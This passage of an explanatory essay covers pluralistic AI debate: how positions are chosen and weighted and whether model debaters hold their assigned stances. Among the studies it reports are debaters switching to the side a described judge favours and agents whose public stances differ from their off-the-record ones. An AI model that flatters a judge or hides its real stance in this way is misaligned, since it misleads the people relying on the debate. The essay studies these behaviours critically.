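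Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested whether models can recognise such repeats. They took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that organises debates into arguments for and against, and had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion five times in the style of Reddit comments. They then joined several rewrites into each passage and asked 12 models how many distinct opinions it contained. One passage contained eight rewrites of only four opinions, and four of the eight repeated the claim that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity.

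The best model, QwQ-32B, gave the right number 36% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 29% of the time. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. Nie and colleagues think the models often mistake a difference in wording for a difference in opinion. If a model like this drew up the list of positions for a debate, it would give some positions extra debaters.

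People did only somewhat better. They gave the right number 44% of the time, and their average error was about one, much like that of the best models. So giving the job to a person wouldn't solve the problem, and the answer key is also open to dispute. On trophy hunting, for example, Kialo lists "helps conservation efforts" and "benefits local communities" as separate opinions. In a debate, these would be two arguments for one position, that trophy hunting should stay legal, and a single debater could use both. A designer has to separate positions from arguments before counting them.

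Training can reduce repetition. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each response, to teach small models to list many distinct perspectives. They mainly rewarded matching perspectives on a reference list, and gave a smaller reward for avoiding repeats. Without the smaller reward, responses kept getting longer during training while coverage stayed about the same. When the two rewards had equal weight, the model repeated itself least, but its coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on prompts with five reference perspectives. On the adjusted OvertonBench, Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.42 after training, compared with 0.39 when only prompted for several views.

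The reference list used in this training comes from ValuePrism, a dataset of perspectives that a language model wrote and people then reviewed. The trained models learn to reproduce the range of views in that list, so they may miss the same views that the language model missed.

### One stance or several

A coarse description of people's views can also hide positions. *How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) tested this on whether to allow animal hunting. Each of the 63 participants wrote down a view, and a dialogue system then showed them five of 364 viewpoints from the website Debate.org. For 31 participants, the system described each viewpoint with a single score from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). For the other 32, it marked each viewpoint as against, neutral or for on five concepts, such as hunters and outdoor activity.

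In both cases, the system considered viewpoints within a set distance of the participant's own and picked the one that added the most new content. But with a single score, the system can't tell apart two viewpoints that object to different things if both score a 2.

Five concepts with three stances each make 15 combinations. The five viewpoints each participant saw covered an average of 13.7 combinations when the system used concepts and 11.0 when it used the single score. All 15 appeared in 22 of the 32 concept sessions but in only one of the 31 single-score sessions. Some of this advantage arises because the researchers measured coverage by counting the same combinations that the concept system was designed to collect.

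Broader coverage didn't clearly help people understand the viewpoints. When participants later tried to recall where one viewpoint stood on each concept, the concept group got 49% right and the single-score group got 44%. Guessing would give 33%. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and the study was so small that it could detect only a large effect.

Participants were right 35% of the time when they or the viewpoint had no stance on a concept, compared with 56% when both took the same side and 51% when they took opposite sides. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a debater should state which parts of the question its position leaves open.

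Using several stances to describe each position is useful for building a list, whether or not it helps people learn more. On a single scale from strict to permissive, "protect gun rights broadly" and "apply existing laws, pass no new ones" might get the same score. Separate stances on new laws, enforcement and constitutional rights would show that they differ. But the designer still has to choose the concepts, and will miss any difference that none of them captures.

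### Who decides what counts as reasonable?

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object to listing viewpoints at all. They ask what counts as reasonable, and for whom, and point out that any list goes out of date as circumstances change. They also argue that a list separates views from the social setting that produces them. In a hospital, for example, a list of opinions would leave out the different duties of a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate, and the different kinds of evidence they accept.

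Even researchers who use the term "Overton pluralism" disagree about where the boundaries lie. One reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' paper complained that PLURALEVAL treats an opinion from a few Reddit comments much like a popular one, and argued that an Overton window has to reflect how common views are. The researchers replied that they follow an existing convention for Overton pluralism. This dispute is easier to handle in a debate, because how common a position is can affect how much weight it gets without determining whether it is included.

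Polling is one reply to Ratto and colleagues, because participants' votes determine the viewpoints and the designer's sense of what is reasonable matters less. But the designer still chooses whom to ask. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and OvertonBench's participants all live in one country. A poll can also miss rare views if the sample is small. With 60 people per question, a view that 1% of the population holds has only a 45% chance of appearing. And a poll can't find an answer that has decent evidence but that hardly anyone has heard of, although Sorensen and colleagues' definition would include it. To find such answers, the designer would have to consult specialists or the research literature.

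Another reply is to publish an explicit threshold, such as 5% support, along with the positions that fell short of it. This isn't neutral either, since the choice of 5% is arbitrary, but critics can see the rule, propose a different one and check which positions it would add. The support figures should come from people rather than from models, because Mundada and colleagues found that models are poor at ranking opinions by popularity.

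Ratto and colleagues' solution is to attach roles to views. They define a role as more than a persona, since it specifies a position in an institution, its obligations, the evidence it may rely on, its relation to other roles, and when it should defer to or challenge them. In the gun debate, a police chief and a gun-shop owner might both say "apply existing laws, pass no new ones". The police chief would argue from the department's workload and arrest records, and the shop owner from the cost of complying with new rules. A judge who knows the roles can take those differences into account.

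But roles don't solve the boundary problem. Somebody has to choose them, and Ratto and colleagues call this choice a governance decision and want systems to record why they included a role and whether anyone objected. They also say that harmful or oppressive perspectives need not take part as equals, which requires a judgment about what is harmful. A role also doesn't determine a position, since police chiefs disagree with one another about gun laws. The proposal is so far untested. Roles seem most useful as information attached to positions already on the list, and as a prompt to ask whose position is missing.

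Wu and Bodhwani suggest another option, which is to let the range of accepted views vary with the group used as the reference. A position with 3% support nationally might have 15% in rural areas, and a debate about a national law could include every position that passes the threshold in at least one region. This approach makes explicit for whom a position counts as reasonable, but it needs much larger surveys. If 60 participants are split equally among four regions, each person makes up almost 7% of their region's sample, so any view that one person holds would pass a 5% threshold. Wu and Bodhwani found no study that measured Overton pluralism by country or subgroup. All four that met their criteria used a single overall population.

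## Can a model argue faithfully for a position it is asked to take?

A model has to argue for each position included in a debate. In our example, a ban on nearly all private gun ownership has an invented 3% support. An Overton debate would include a debater for the ban, a distributional debate would give it a few words, and a user might ask for it directly. In each case, a model has to defend a position it might never defend unprompted, and do so well enough for the judge to take it seriously. Every debate with several sides therefore needs steerable models, whichever kind of pluralism is used to choose the positions.

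Making steerable pluralism the goal also lets someone choose which positions the debate includes. Even if a model can argue convincingly for any position, a user can still leave out the most important one.

### Letting users choose the positions

The main argument for letting users request positions is relevance. A city councillor who is about to vote on car-free streets may know that shopkeepers, bus drivers and wheelchair users are coming to the meeting. A debate between those three would help the councillor more than one between positions from a national survey. Another argument is autonomy, since the person who must make and answer for the decision has some claim to choose which considerations to hear. If a developer fixes the list instead, users may not notice that someone made a choice.

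But people can't request a view they have never heard of, and they have little reason to request one they dislike. The councillor might not think of residents on the surrounding streets, who would get the diverted traffic. If the councillor also judges the debate, the verdict will seem to have been tested against opposing views, even though the debate left out the most serious opponent.

The argument from autonomy is weaker when the requester chooses for other people. Suppose an AI company uses debates to set its chatbot's policy on gun questions. The users affected by the policy didn't choose the debaters, so the company can't justify its choice by appealing to their autonomy. It can still justify the choice by relevance, for example if it requests the policy's harshest critics.

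Models may make omissions worse, since Mundada and colleagues found that answers cover fewer opinions once the user has revealed a belief. A reasonable safeguard is to let users add positions and to show them which surveyed positions their request left out, so that if they ignore those positions, they do so knowingly.

### Arguing against a model's own belief

Carro and colleagues, whose debaters tended to choose the side the judge seemed to favour, also tested how well models argue for positions they don't believe in. They started with 250 moral scenarios and 50 contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded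 the questions and dropped every one on which any model became inconsistent, which left 145. This filter makes it fairer to call the remaining answers beliefs, but it probably removed many of the questions on which the models were least settled.

The models tended to choose the judge's side when they were given a description of the judge. In one example, the model put duty above revenge, so the judge was described as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. Without a description, the models rarely chose the side they didn't believe in. The difference was significant whether or not the model had an opponent (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched sides more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often with one. The prompt told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, so switching may have been a sensible tactic rather than flattery.

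In the debates themselves, each model argued both for and against its beliefs. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged, without playing any persona. The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A debater with rating *E*<sub>1</sub> should beat one with rating *E*<sub>2</sub> with this probability:

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

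When both sides wrote at the same time, o3 had a rating of 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, GPT-4o had −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. All four had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs than when they argued against them, but the size of the difference varied. In debates where the two sides took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly as persuasive as o3 when each defended its own belief. Claude's overall rating was only 6.0, compared with 107.6 for o3, largely because Claude did much worse when it argued against its belief.

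But the arguments against a model's belief were at least as good. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It preferred the argument against the belief on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). Models were slightly more aggressive when arguing against their beliefs, and GPT-5-chat picked those arguments as the less aggressive of the pair 46.4% of the time.

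To explain why better arguments would lose, Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and tends to produce longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like quality. They add that this may not carry over to AI systems. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already favored one side. On any given question, it picked the same side in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its own beliefs played a substantial part. If those beliefs resemble the debaters', a model defending its own belief will often win because the judge already agrees. The four debaters shared many priorities, such as putting obeying the law above keeping a promise, which gives some reason to expect that the judge shares them too. The debaters also wrote for a persona that the judge never played, so some of their appeals may not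 have persuaded it.

The quality ratings are therefore more informative about steerability than the wins and losses. They suggest that models can write a clear and well-supported case for a position they wouldn't choose, although the ratings came from another AI model and no human judges took part.

### Equal time for unequal sides

Whatever its cause, the belief advantage matters for any debate that claims to treat its sides equally. Suppose one model argues both sides of a debate, with 500 words each, and is 100 Elo points stronger on the side it believes (an invented figure). By the formula above, that side wins 64% of the time. An observer who sees that both sides are represented and get the same number of words might take the 64% as a sign that the position is better.

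Swapping the speaking order doesn't remove the advantage, because it comes from the position being argued. A designer could give each position to a model that believes it, but if most models share the same beliefs, there may be no model that believes an unpopular position. Mixing models also creates a new inequality between the debaters, since o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80% of their simultaneous debates.

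A debate's designer can remove the advantage of speaking second. When debaters took turns, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and also had the last word. If order didn't matter, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 such debates between each pair of models, and would win more than 162 only about 2% of the time. In five of the six pairings, all but o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won far more debates than chance would produce. Having both sides write at once removes the advantage, and running every debate in both orders averages it out. With six positions there are 720 possible orders, so rotating who speaks last is more practical than running them all.

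### Do debaters drift from their positions?

A debater could also start with its assigned position and then drift from it. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) found this with models that are now old. Agents with Republican or Democratic life stories debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was. A third agent's only instruction was "You are an American", and its ratings represented the model's default view. The partisan agents moved towards that view, mostly in the first round. They did so even when the default agent was absent, and even when Republicans talked only to other Republicans.

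To test whether the default view was responsible, Taubenfeld and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers the model had written in the role of a Republican. The agents kept their life stories, but their ratings moved with the new default view. The most effective training lowered the default agent's rating of racism as a problem from 8.4 out of 10 to 0.4, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59% to 57%. Training might therefore hold a debater to a position better than a prompt does, although each position would need its own trained model.

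Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and ten rounds per debate. Republican agents again tended to move towards the neutral agent, while Democratic and neutral agents mostly stayed where they were. On gun control, however, the Republican agent began fairly agreeable and then hardened its opposition. Contrary to the earlier result, agents of the same party sometimes pushed each other to stronger views, as when two Democrats debated gun violence with a neutral agent present. Republican agents also moved sharply away from their opening position when the researchers announced the closing statement, and hardly at all when they didn't. But the format called for closing statements that reflect shifts in opinion, which partly invited this movement.

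Assigning a model a side resembles an AI debate more closely than assigning it a party loyalty does. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) told one model to support a controversial statement and another to oppose it in a 20-turn conversation. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their stance in both roles, and some GPT models that began as opponents became more supportive of the statement. Grok 4.1 kept an extreme stance throughout.

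*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* reports that models changed position far less. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group, models chose the same option at their last turn as they had at the start.

These results seem to conflict, but the studies differ in ways that could explain most of the gap.

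| Study | Where the position came from | Models | Measure of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Party persona | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Solar 10.7B | The agent's own rating, 0 to 10 |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Party persona | Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 2.5 | Another model's score for each statement, 1 to 7 |
| Ko and Geiping | Assigned side | Mostly small models from 2024 and 2025 | The agent's own questionnaire answers, 1 to 5 |
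| *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* | The model's own first answer | GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling | The survey option it selected |

Whether a model holds its position probably depends most on where the position came from. A model that starts from its own answer has no other default to drift back to. High stability in that setting is consistent with drift in partisan agents, because in both cases models end up near their own view. It is weak evidence that a model would hold a position someone else gave it.

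The measures also differ in how much movement they can detect. An agent's rating can fall by a point or two without the agent choosing a different survey option. In the survey experiment, for example, Qwen3.8-27B rated its agreement with its own earlier statement on a scale from 1 to 7. When it and its partner disagreed, the rating was 5.81 after it read the partner's argument and 6.74 after it read neutral filler, but the probability that it would choose the same option hardly changed.

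Another problem with self-ratings is that a judge reads only what the debater writes. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared agents' public and off-the-record stances and found that they diverged more when the relationship between the agents encouraged agreement. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal states of models that gave in to a unanimous majority and found that the models could still represent a premise of their original answer. A debater might therefore report a softer view while arguing its side in full, or do the reverse. Scoring the text, as Bandaru and colleagues did, suits a debate better, although their scorer was a small model, Mistral 7B.

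A persona is different from an advocate. A simulated Republican may reasonably change their mind after a good argument, but a debater with an assigned side is expected to keep defending it, as a lawyer would. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they weren't allowed to concede. Drift in personas is therefore only weak evidence that advocates would give up their side. The softening that Ko and Geiping found is more worrying, because their models had assigned sides.

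A further test in the survey experiment shows that recent models can oppose a view on request, at least for one reply. Without any instruction about tone, members strongly agreed with their partners in 64.7% to 92.4% of replies, depending on the group. The test gave one member a private instruction to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. All 300 of the resulting replies disagreed, 26.7% of them strongly, whereas 52.3% of the original replies at the same points had strongly agreed. An outside model judged the opposing replies to be even more hostile than their own labels suggested. The test stopped after the partner's answer, so it doesn't show whether the models would keep opposing a view for a whole debate.

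### Moderate positions

Some positions are hard to convey even in a single argument. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked models to write an argument from one of five stances on a proposition. A second copy of the same model then read the argument and judged which stance it expressed. Across 112 debate topics, GPT-5.4 identified the original stance 59.3% of the time, but this rate varied widely between stances.

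| Assigned stance | Share recovered by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

Most of the errors turned a moderate stance into the extreme one on the same side. An error can come from the writer or from the model reading the argument. To tell which, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether people should abandon AI. When the assigned stance was "disagree", they mostly recognised it, while the model read it as "disagree strongly". But when the assigned stance was "agree", the majority of the nine judged all 20 arguments to be against the proposition, so GPT-5.4 had argued for the wrong side. This was one unusual topic, and reversals made up only 1.8% of outcomes across all 112 topics.

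In the gun debate, the debater for the mixed position, that some regulation is necessary but gun rights should stand, could easily sound like the debater for stricter laws. The judge would then in effect hear five positions instead of six. Liu and colleagues raised overall recovery to 77.5% by telling GPT-5.4 to check its work from the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer and giving it more time to reason. Designers can also test for the problem before a debate by asking people who don't know the assignments which position each opening statement defends. A model is a poor substitute for these readers. On the arguments about abandoning AI, individual readers matched the majority's label 74.3% of the time, while GPT-5.4 matched it only 47.2% of the time.

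### Can a position be present without its reasons?

A debater can hold the right position at the right strength and still leave out most of the reasons people have for it. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five models on the same questions. The main collection was 195 debates from *The New York Times*, with 1,039 essays by invited writers. An argument counted as unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same one. 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% for models that saw only the question.

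Much of that gap is a difference in which positions appear at all, and a good list of positions would narrow it. For a debater, the more relevant comparison is between essays that share a main argument. In those essays, 41.0% of the supporting reasons people gave were unique, compared with 9.1% of those the models gave. Asking the models for diverse essays raised their share to 22.9%.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test similar to assigning a debater a position. They gave each model a human writer's main argument, a short biography and a description of the writer's tone, and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. When one model wrote as several different writers who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its reasons were unique on average. When five different models wrote as the same writer, 6.8% of the reasons were unique. A more detailed persona therefore makes the reasons slightly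 more varied, but switching to another company's model adds few new ones.

The models also tended to give general principles and hedged recommendations, while people often used a specific case, such as what Hurricane Sandy revealed about flood protection. On the gun question, a model might defend "apply existing laws, pass no new ones" with a general point about enforcement and leave out the gun-shop owner's worry about paperwork. The position would be on the list and have its full share of words, but some people who hold it might not recognise their own view.

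In the five-seat distributional debate, three or four debaters argue for stricter laws. If they are all models with the same instructions, they will probably repeat one another, so the extra seats will emphasize their position without adding new reasons for it.

The comparison may exaggerate the loss. The newspaper presumably invited writers who would say different things, so ordinary supporters might repeat each other more. The analysis of shared arguments covers only 16 of the debates. Kim and colleagues also stress that an unusual reason isn't necessarily a good one. Still, the same gap appeared in longer essays from *Boston Review*, where 42.2% of people's reasons and 16.3% of the models' were unique.

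One possible remedy is to give debaters the reasons people hold a position, as well as the position itself. Surveys like OvertonBench already collect short statements from people who hold each view, and a debater could draw on them. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, because their models received only the main argument. Even if it worked, an AI judge might not favor the resulting arguments. All six automated evaluators in their study preferred essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, in 59% to 75% of debates.

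## Should a position's weight match the number of people who hold it?

In the gun control example, 61% of participants want stricter laws. That position would get 61% of the debate under proportional weights and a sixth under equal weights. Which is fairer depends on what the debate is supposed to treat equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists opinions, interests and discourses among the things a representative can represent, and each implies a different way of counting.

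### Counting people

The case for proportional weight is that every participant's view matters equally, so each participant should have an equal share of the debate. In a 3,000-word debate with 60 participants, each position would get 50 words per supporter. Giving positions equal weight would instead give people unequal shares. The ban and stricter laws would each get 500 words, so one supporter of the ban would get about 20 times as much of the debate as one supporter of stricter laws, only because fewer people support the ban.

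The argument from equal standing, which also supports giving every citizen one vote, is more convincing for votes, or for shares in a reported result, than for speaking time. A vote is a share of power over the outcome, so two people with the same opinion each have a claim to one. Speaking time is for informing the judge, who doesn't need to hear a well-made argument again because a second person supports it. If 500 words are enough to make the case for stricter laws, its supporters lose little by not getting more.

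### Counting discourses

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) argue in *Discursive Representation* that a democratic forum can represent discourses, or shared ways of understanding an issue, as well as people. A discourse includes typical metaphors and assumptions about what exists, who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. In one discourse on crime, for example, offenders are psychologically disturbed and should face retribution. In another, crime is a rational choice and should be deterred. In a third, crime has social causes and should be addressed through social policy. In a fourth, offenders are cut off from society and should go through restorative justice, in which they make amends to those they harmed.

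Dryzek and Niemeyer want every relevant discourse in the forum, however many people subscribe to it. Their main reason is that policies improve when people criticise them from several directions, and a criticism can be useful even if few people share it. They point out that the Catholic Church used to appoint a "Devil's Advocate" to argue against proposed saints, whether or not anyone opposed their sainthood.

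Research on groups has found that people who already lean one way tend to move further in that direction after discussing an issue together, so a panel that reproduces the public's lean may exaggerate it. Research has also found that a message's influence depends more on how often people repeat it than on how many people present it. If the judge of an AI debate reacts the same way, proportional speaking time could give the majority position more influence than its share of supporters justifies.

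Their moral argument is that counting each person once can leave out part of what that person cares about. They describe a government employee who prefers party Y on moral grounds but votes for party X because Y's budget cuts might eliminate the employee's job. The vote reflects only the worry about the job, while a forum that represents discourses would also include the moral preference.

A liberal could reply that people should settle such conflicts themselves before anyone represents them, because that is part of being autonomous. Dryzek and Niemeyer answer that this may require people to suppress part of themselves, which also shows little respect for autonomy. The employee does have reasons on both sides, but the vote was the employee's own decision about which mattered more. A forum that reopens the conflict gives that decision less force.

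Another objection is that nobody elects the representative of a discourse, and someone has to decide which discourses exist. One method that Dryzek and Niemeyer propose is Q methodology, in which people rank 35 to 60 statements about an issue. A statistical analysis then finds common patterns in the rankings, and the people who fit a pattern best can represent it. This gives social scientists a lot of power. To limit it, Dryzek and Niemeyer would take the statements from ordinary political language, use several methods, and ask the chosen representatives whether the description of their discourse fits them. Even so, they accept that different methods can find different sets of discourses. If every discourse gets equal weight, the choice of method would change how much of the debate each side gets.

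The seriousness of the objection depends on what the forum does. A later article, summarised in Political Science Now's *Systemic Representation*, proposes judging unelected representatives by standards that vary with their place in the democratic system. By that reasoning, a debate that only informs a reader would need less authorisation than one that sets a company's policy.

Choosing the people who best fit a discourse may also mean choosing extremists, since most people draw on several discourses. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest using strongly committed representatives to generate ideas and representatives with more mixed views to reach a verdict. An AI debate divides the work similarly, between committed debaters and a judge.

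Applying Dryzek and Niemeyer's argument to AI debate takes some care, because a discourse isn't a position. A discourse about individual liberty could support both "protect gun rights broadly" and "let each state decide". Their argument is about different ways of reasoning, so it supports including varied reasons at least as much as including many answers. It requires a competent spokesperson for each discourse, but not equal speaking time. They also leave open how the forum should reach decisions, with voting as one option. A debate could therefore give every discourse a full hearing and still count each person equally when reporting support.

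### How generative social choice builds a slate

A designer who wants proportional weights needs to know which positions people hold and how many people each one represents. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find out both. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts from a fixed list of options. In this method, a language model writes the options after reading people's stated opinions.

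Suppose *n* people take part and the designer wants a slate of *k* statements. Each statement should represent about *n*/*k* people. The process works as follows:

1. People describe their views in their own words.
2. A model writes candidate statements for groups of people with similar views, and predicts how well each statement would capture each person's view.
3. For each candidate, the process finds the *n*/*k* people who would rate it highest and notes the lowest rating among them. The candidate with the best lowest rating joins the slate.
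4. Those *n*/*k* people leave the pool, and the process repeats with everyone else until the slate has *k* statements.

The process aims for a property called balanced justified representation. Let *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*α*) be person *i*'s rating of statement *α*. A slate has the property if there is a way to match each person *i* to one statement on it, *ω*(*i*), with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* meet all three of these conditions:

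- *S* contains at least *n*/*k* people.
- Everyone in *S* rates *α* at *θ* or higher.
- Everyone in *S* rates their own matched statement below *θ*.

In other words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and some statement *α* would represent all its members to a given standard, then at least one member must already be represented to that standard. *α* can be any possible statement, whether or not the model wrote it.

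In a small example, three statements represent six people, with two people assigned to each statement. Four people rate any statement for stricter gun laws at 5 and any statement for gun rights at 1. The other two do the reverse. A slate with one statement for stricter laws and two for gun rights fails, because the stricter-laws statement can represent only two of its four supporters. At least two supporters are then assigned a statement they rate at 1, although two people are enough to deserve a statement and both would rate a second stricter-laws statement at 5. A slate with two statements for stricter laws and one for gun rights passes, because everyone gets a statement they rate at 5.

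Without the limit of two people per statement, the first slate would pass, because all four supporters of stricter laws could share one statement. The limit makes the slate proportional, but it also leaves small groups unprotected. If only one of the six wanted a ban on guns, that person would have no claim to a statement. With a slate of five, the same is true of any group smaller than 20% of participants.

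Balanced justified representation also favours specific statements over vague ones. Fish and colleagues imagine two people, each with a statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. Both people rate each of two compromise statements 2. Some older fairness rules add up each person's ratings across the slate, so they would require the two compromises. Balanced justified representation requires the two specific statements, because each person needs one that fits well. This suits a debate, where debaters need definite positions to defend.

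Fish and colleagues proved that their process always produces a slate with this property if the model writes the best possible statements and predicts every rating perfectly. Real models don't meet these conditions. When GPT-4o predicted people's ratings of statements on a scale from 0 to 6, it was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time.

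### Five statements about abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion, matching the sample to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. The process produced five statements from the residents' answers.

Three of the five statements say that abortion should be legal and that the decision belongs to the woman. They differ mainly in emphasis, such as access, privacy or the role of her doctor. Another says abortion should be illegal in most cases because life begins at conception. The last says abortion should not be used as birth control but should be allowed when the mother's life is in danger, and early in pregnancy after rape or incest. It also says more education is needed to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

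To test the slate, the researchers asked 100 new people how well each statement captured their view. They then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 people, 54 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", the two highest ratings. Only one gave a rating below "well", the middle of the scale.

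For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the original survey answers and asked it to write five statements directly. That slate did almost as well as the proportional one. Its average rating was 5.15 out of 6, compared with 5.31, and 78 people chose one of the top two ratings, compared with 84. It also covered a wider range of positions, including a limit after the first or second trimester and a ban in all cases, neither of which appears on the proportional slate.

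The researchers also looked for groups that would have a complaint about each slate. The largest such group had five people for the proportional slate and nine for GPT-4o's. The five felt that the statement for a total ban captured their view exceptionally, while their matched statement didn't. Both groups are well below the 20 people needed to violate balanced justified representation, although the researchers could check only the statements on the two slates.

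A debate designer would do better to merge the three similar statements and treat the slate of five as three positions with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%. If each statement had its own debater, three debaters would make nearly the same case, and the last section showed that models in this situation mostly repeat one another.

The merged list would still leave out some people. When Fish and colleagues sorted the original participants by their favourite among five example statements, about eight of the 100 preferred the one that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. No statement on the final slate expresses this position. Fish and colleagues note that the group is too small for their rule to guarantee it a statement. A designer who wants to cover all reasonable positions would still add a debater for this one, since it is a distinct and well-known policy.

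### What PROSE changes

A fixed number of statements makes it hard for small groups to be represented, and it counts long and short statements equally. In a successor paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number with a word budget. Their system is called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine).

The system divides a budget of words among groups with similar views, and every person controls an equal share. In three of the tests, 80 people shared 160 words, or two words each, so a group of ten could claim a 20-word statement and a group of five could claim a ten-word one. The system chooses the number of statements as it divides the budget. If that number had been fixed at five, a group would have needed 16 people to claim a statement.

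Boehmer and colleagues also argue for proportional space. Suppose nine people share an opinion and one person holds the opposite. They say a slate that gives both opinions equal space would be highly misleading, and their rule would give 90% of the words to the majority opinion. This makes sense for a summary of what people think, because readers tend to take space as a sign of support. A debate can show each position's support as a percentage, so it doesn't need to convey support through speaking time.

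PROSE also has a guarantee that allows for mistakes by the model, though it weakens as the model becomes less accurate. Suppose the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, and its statements attract only 80% of the supporters that the best possible statement would. A group would then need to be 25% larger to be covered, and the guarantee would only be that at least one member gets a statement no more than two points below the standard the group could have had.

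The tests used patients' reviews of birth control and obesity drugs, and residents' suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6. A version limited to five statements of any length averaged between 2.76 and 3.20, even though its slates were two to three times as long. Boehmer and colleagues found that five statements often left some people with a very poor match. However, GPT-4o both wrote the statements and gave all these scores. The scoring used a different method from the one inside PROSE, but nobody asked the reviewers or residents what they thought of the result. The abortion study is better evidence that people feel represented, because its participants rated the statements themselves.

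### Whose numbers count?

Giving positions weight in proportion to their support requires choosing which population to count. Suppose 80% of a country's city dwellers and 20% of its rural residents favour option A. If half the country lives in cities, A has 50% support nationally. In a region with the same urban and rural support rates but 70% of people living in cities, A has 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. Proportional weighting would therefore give A half the debate if the whole country is counted, but 62% of it if only the region is.

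Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds of reference population: a whole population, a country or region used as a point of comparison, and a subgroup defined by social characteristics such as age. A model can match the national average in a survey but miss the average for people under 30 in the same survey, or the reverse.

For a public decision, the obvious reference population is the people it affects, but they don't always form a clear group. A city's car-free streets affect commuters who live outside the city and can't vote there. A chatbot that answers questions worldwide has no electorate. Dryzek and Niemeyer consider such cases particularly suitable for representing discourses, because one can list the main ways of thinking about world trade without first deciding who belongs to the relevant public. Such a list makes it easier to choose which views to include, but it can't show what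 percentage of people hold each view, which would require a defined population.

### When the total is right and both groups are wrong

A model can match the chosen population perfectly and still misrepresent everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two groups of equal size and a question with two options. People in group 1 choose A with probability 0.8, and people in group 2 choose A with probability 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities is wrong about both groups but still matches the population as a whole, where 50% choose A.

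| | People who choose A | Model's estimate | Total variation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Total variation error is half the sum of the absolute differences across all options. For group 1, the model is 0.6 too low on A and 0.6 too high on B, so the error is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. For both groups together, the average for A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The model's average is also 0.5, so the combined error is zero.

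If a debate uses only the overall shares, this mistake doesn't change the weights, because A and B each get half the time either way. It becomes serious when the debate also reports who holds each view. The judge might hear that city dwellers oppose a policy that most of them support, and debaters might invent reasons for their opposition. It also matters if someone reuses the model for one group alone. A debate for group 1 should give A 80% of the time, but the model would give it 20%. Checking the overall shares can't reveal the mistake, so a designer who makes claims about groups needs survey data for each one.

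### Can models supply the numbers?

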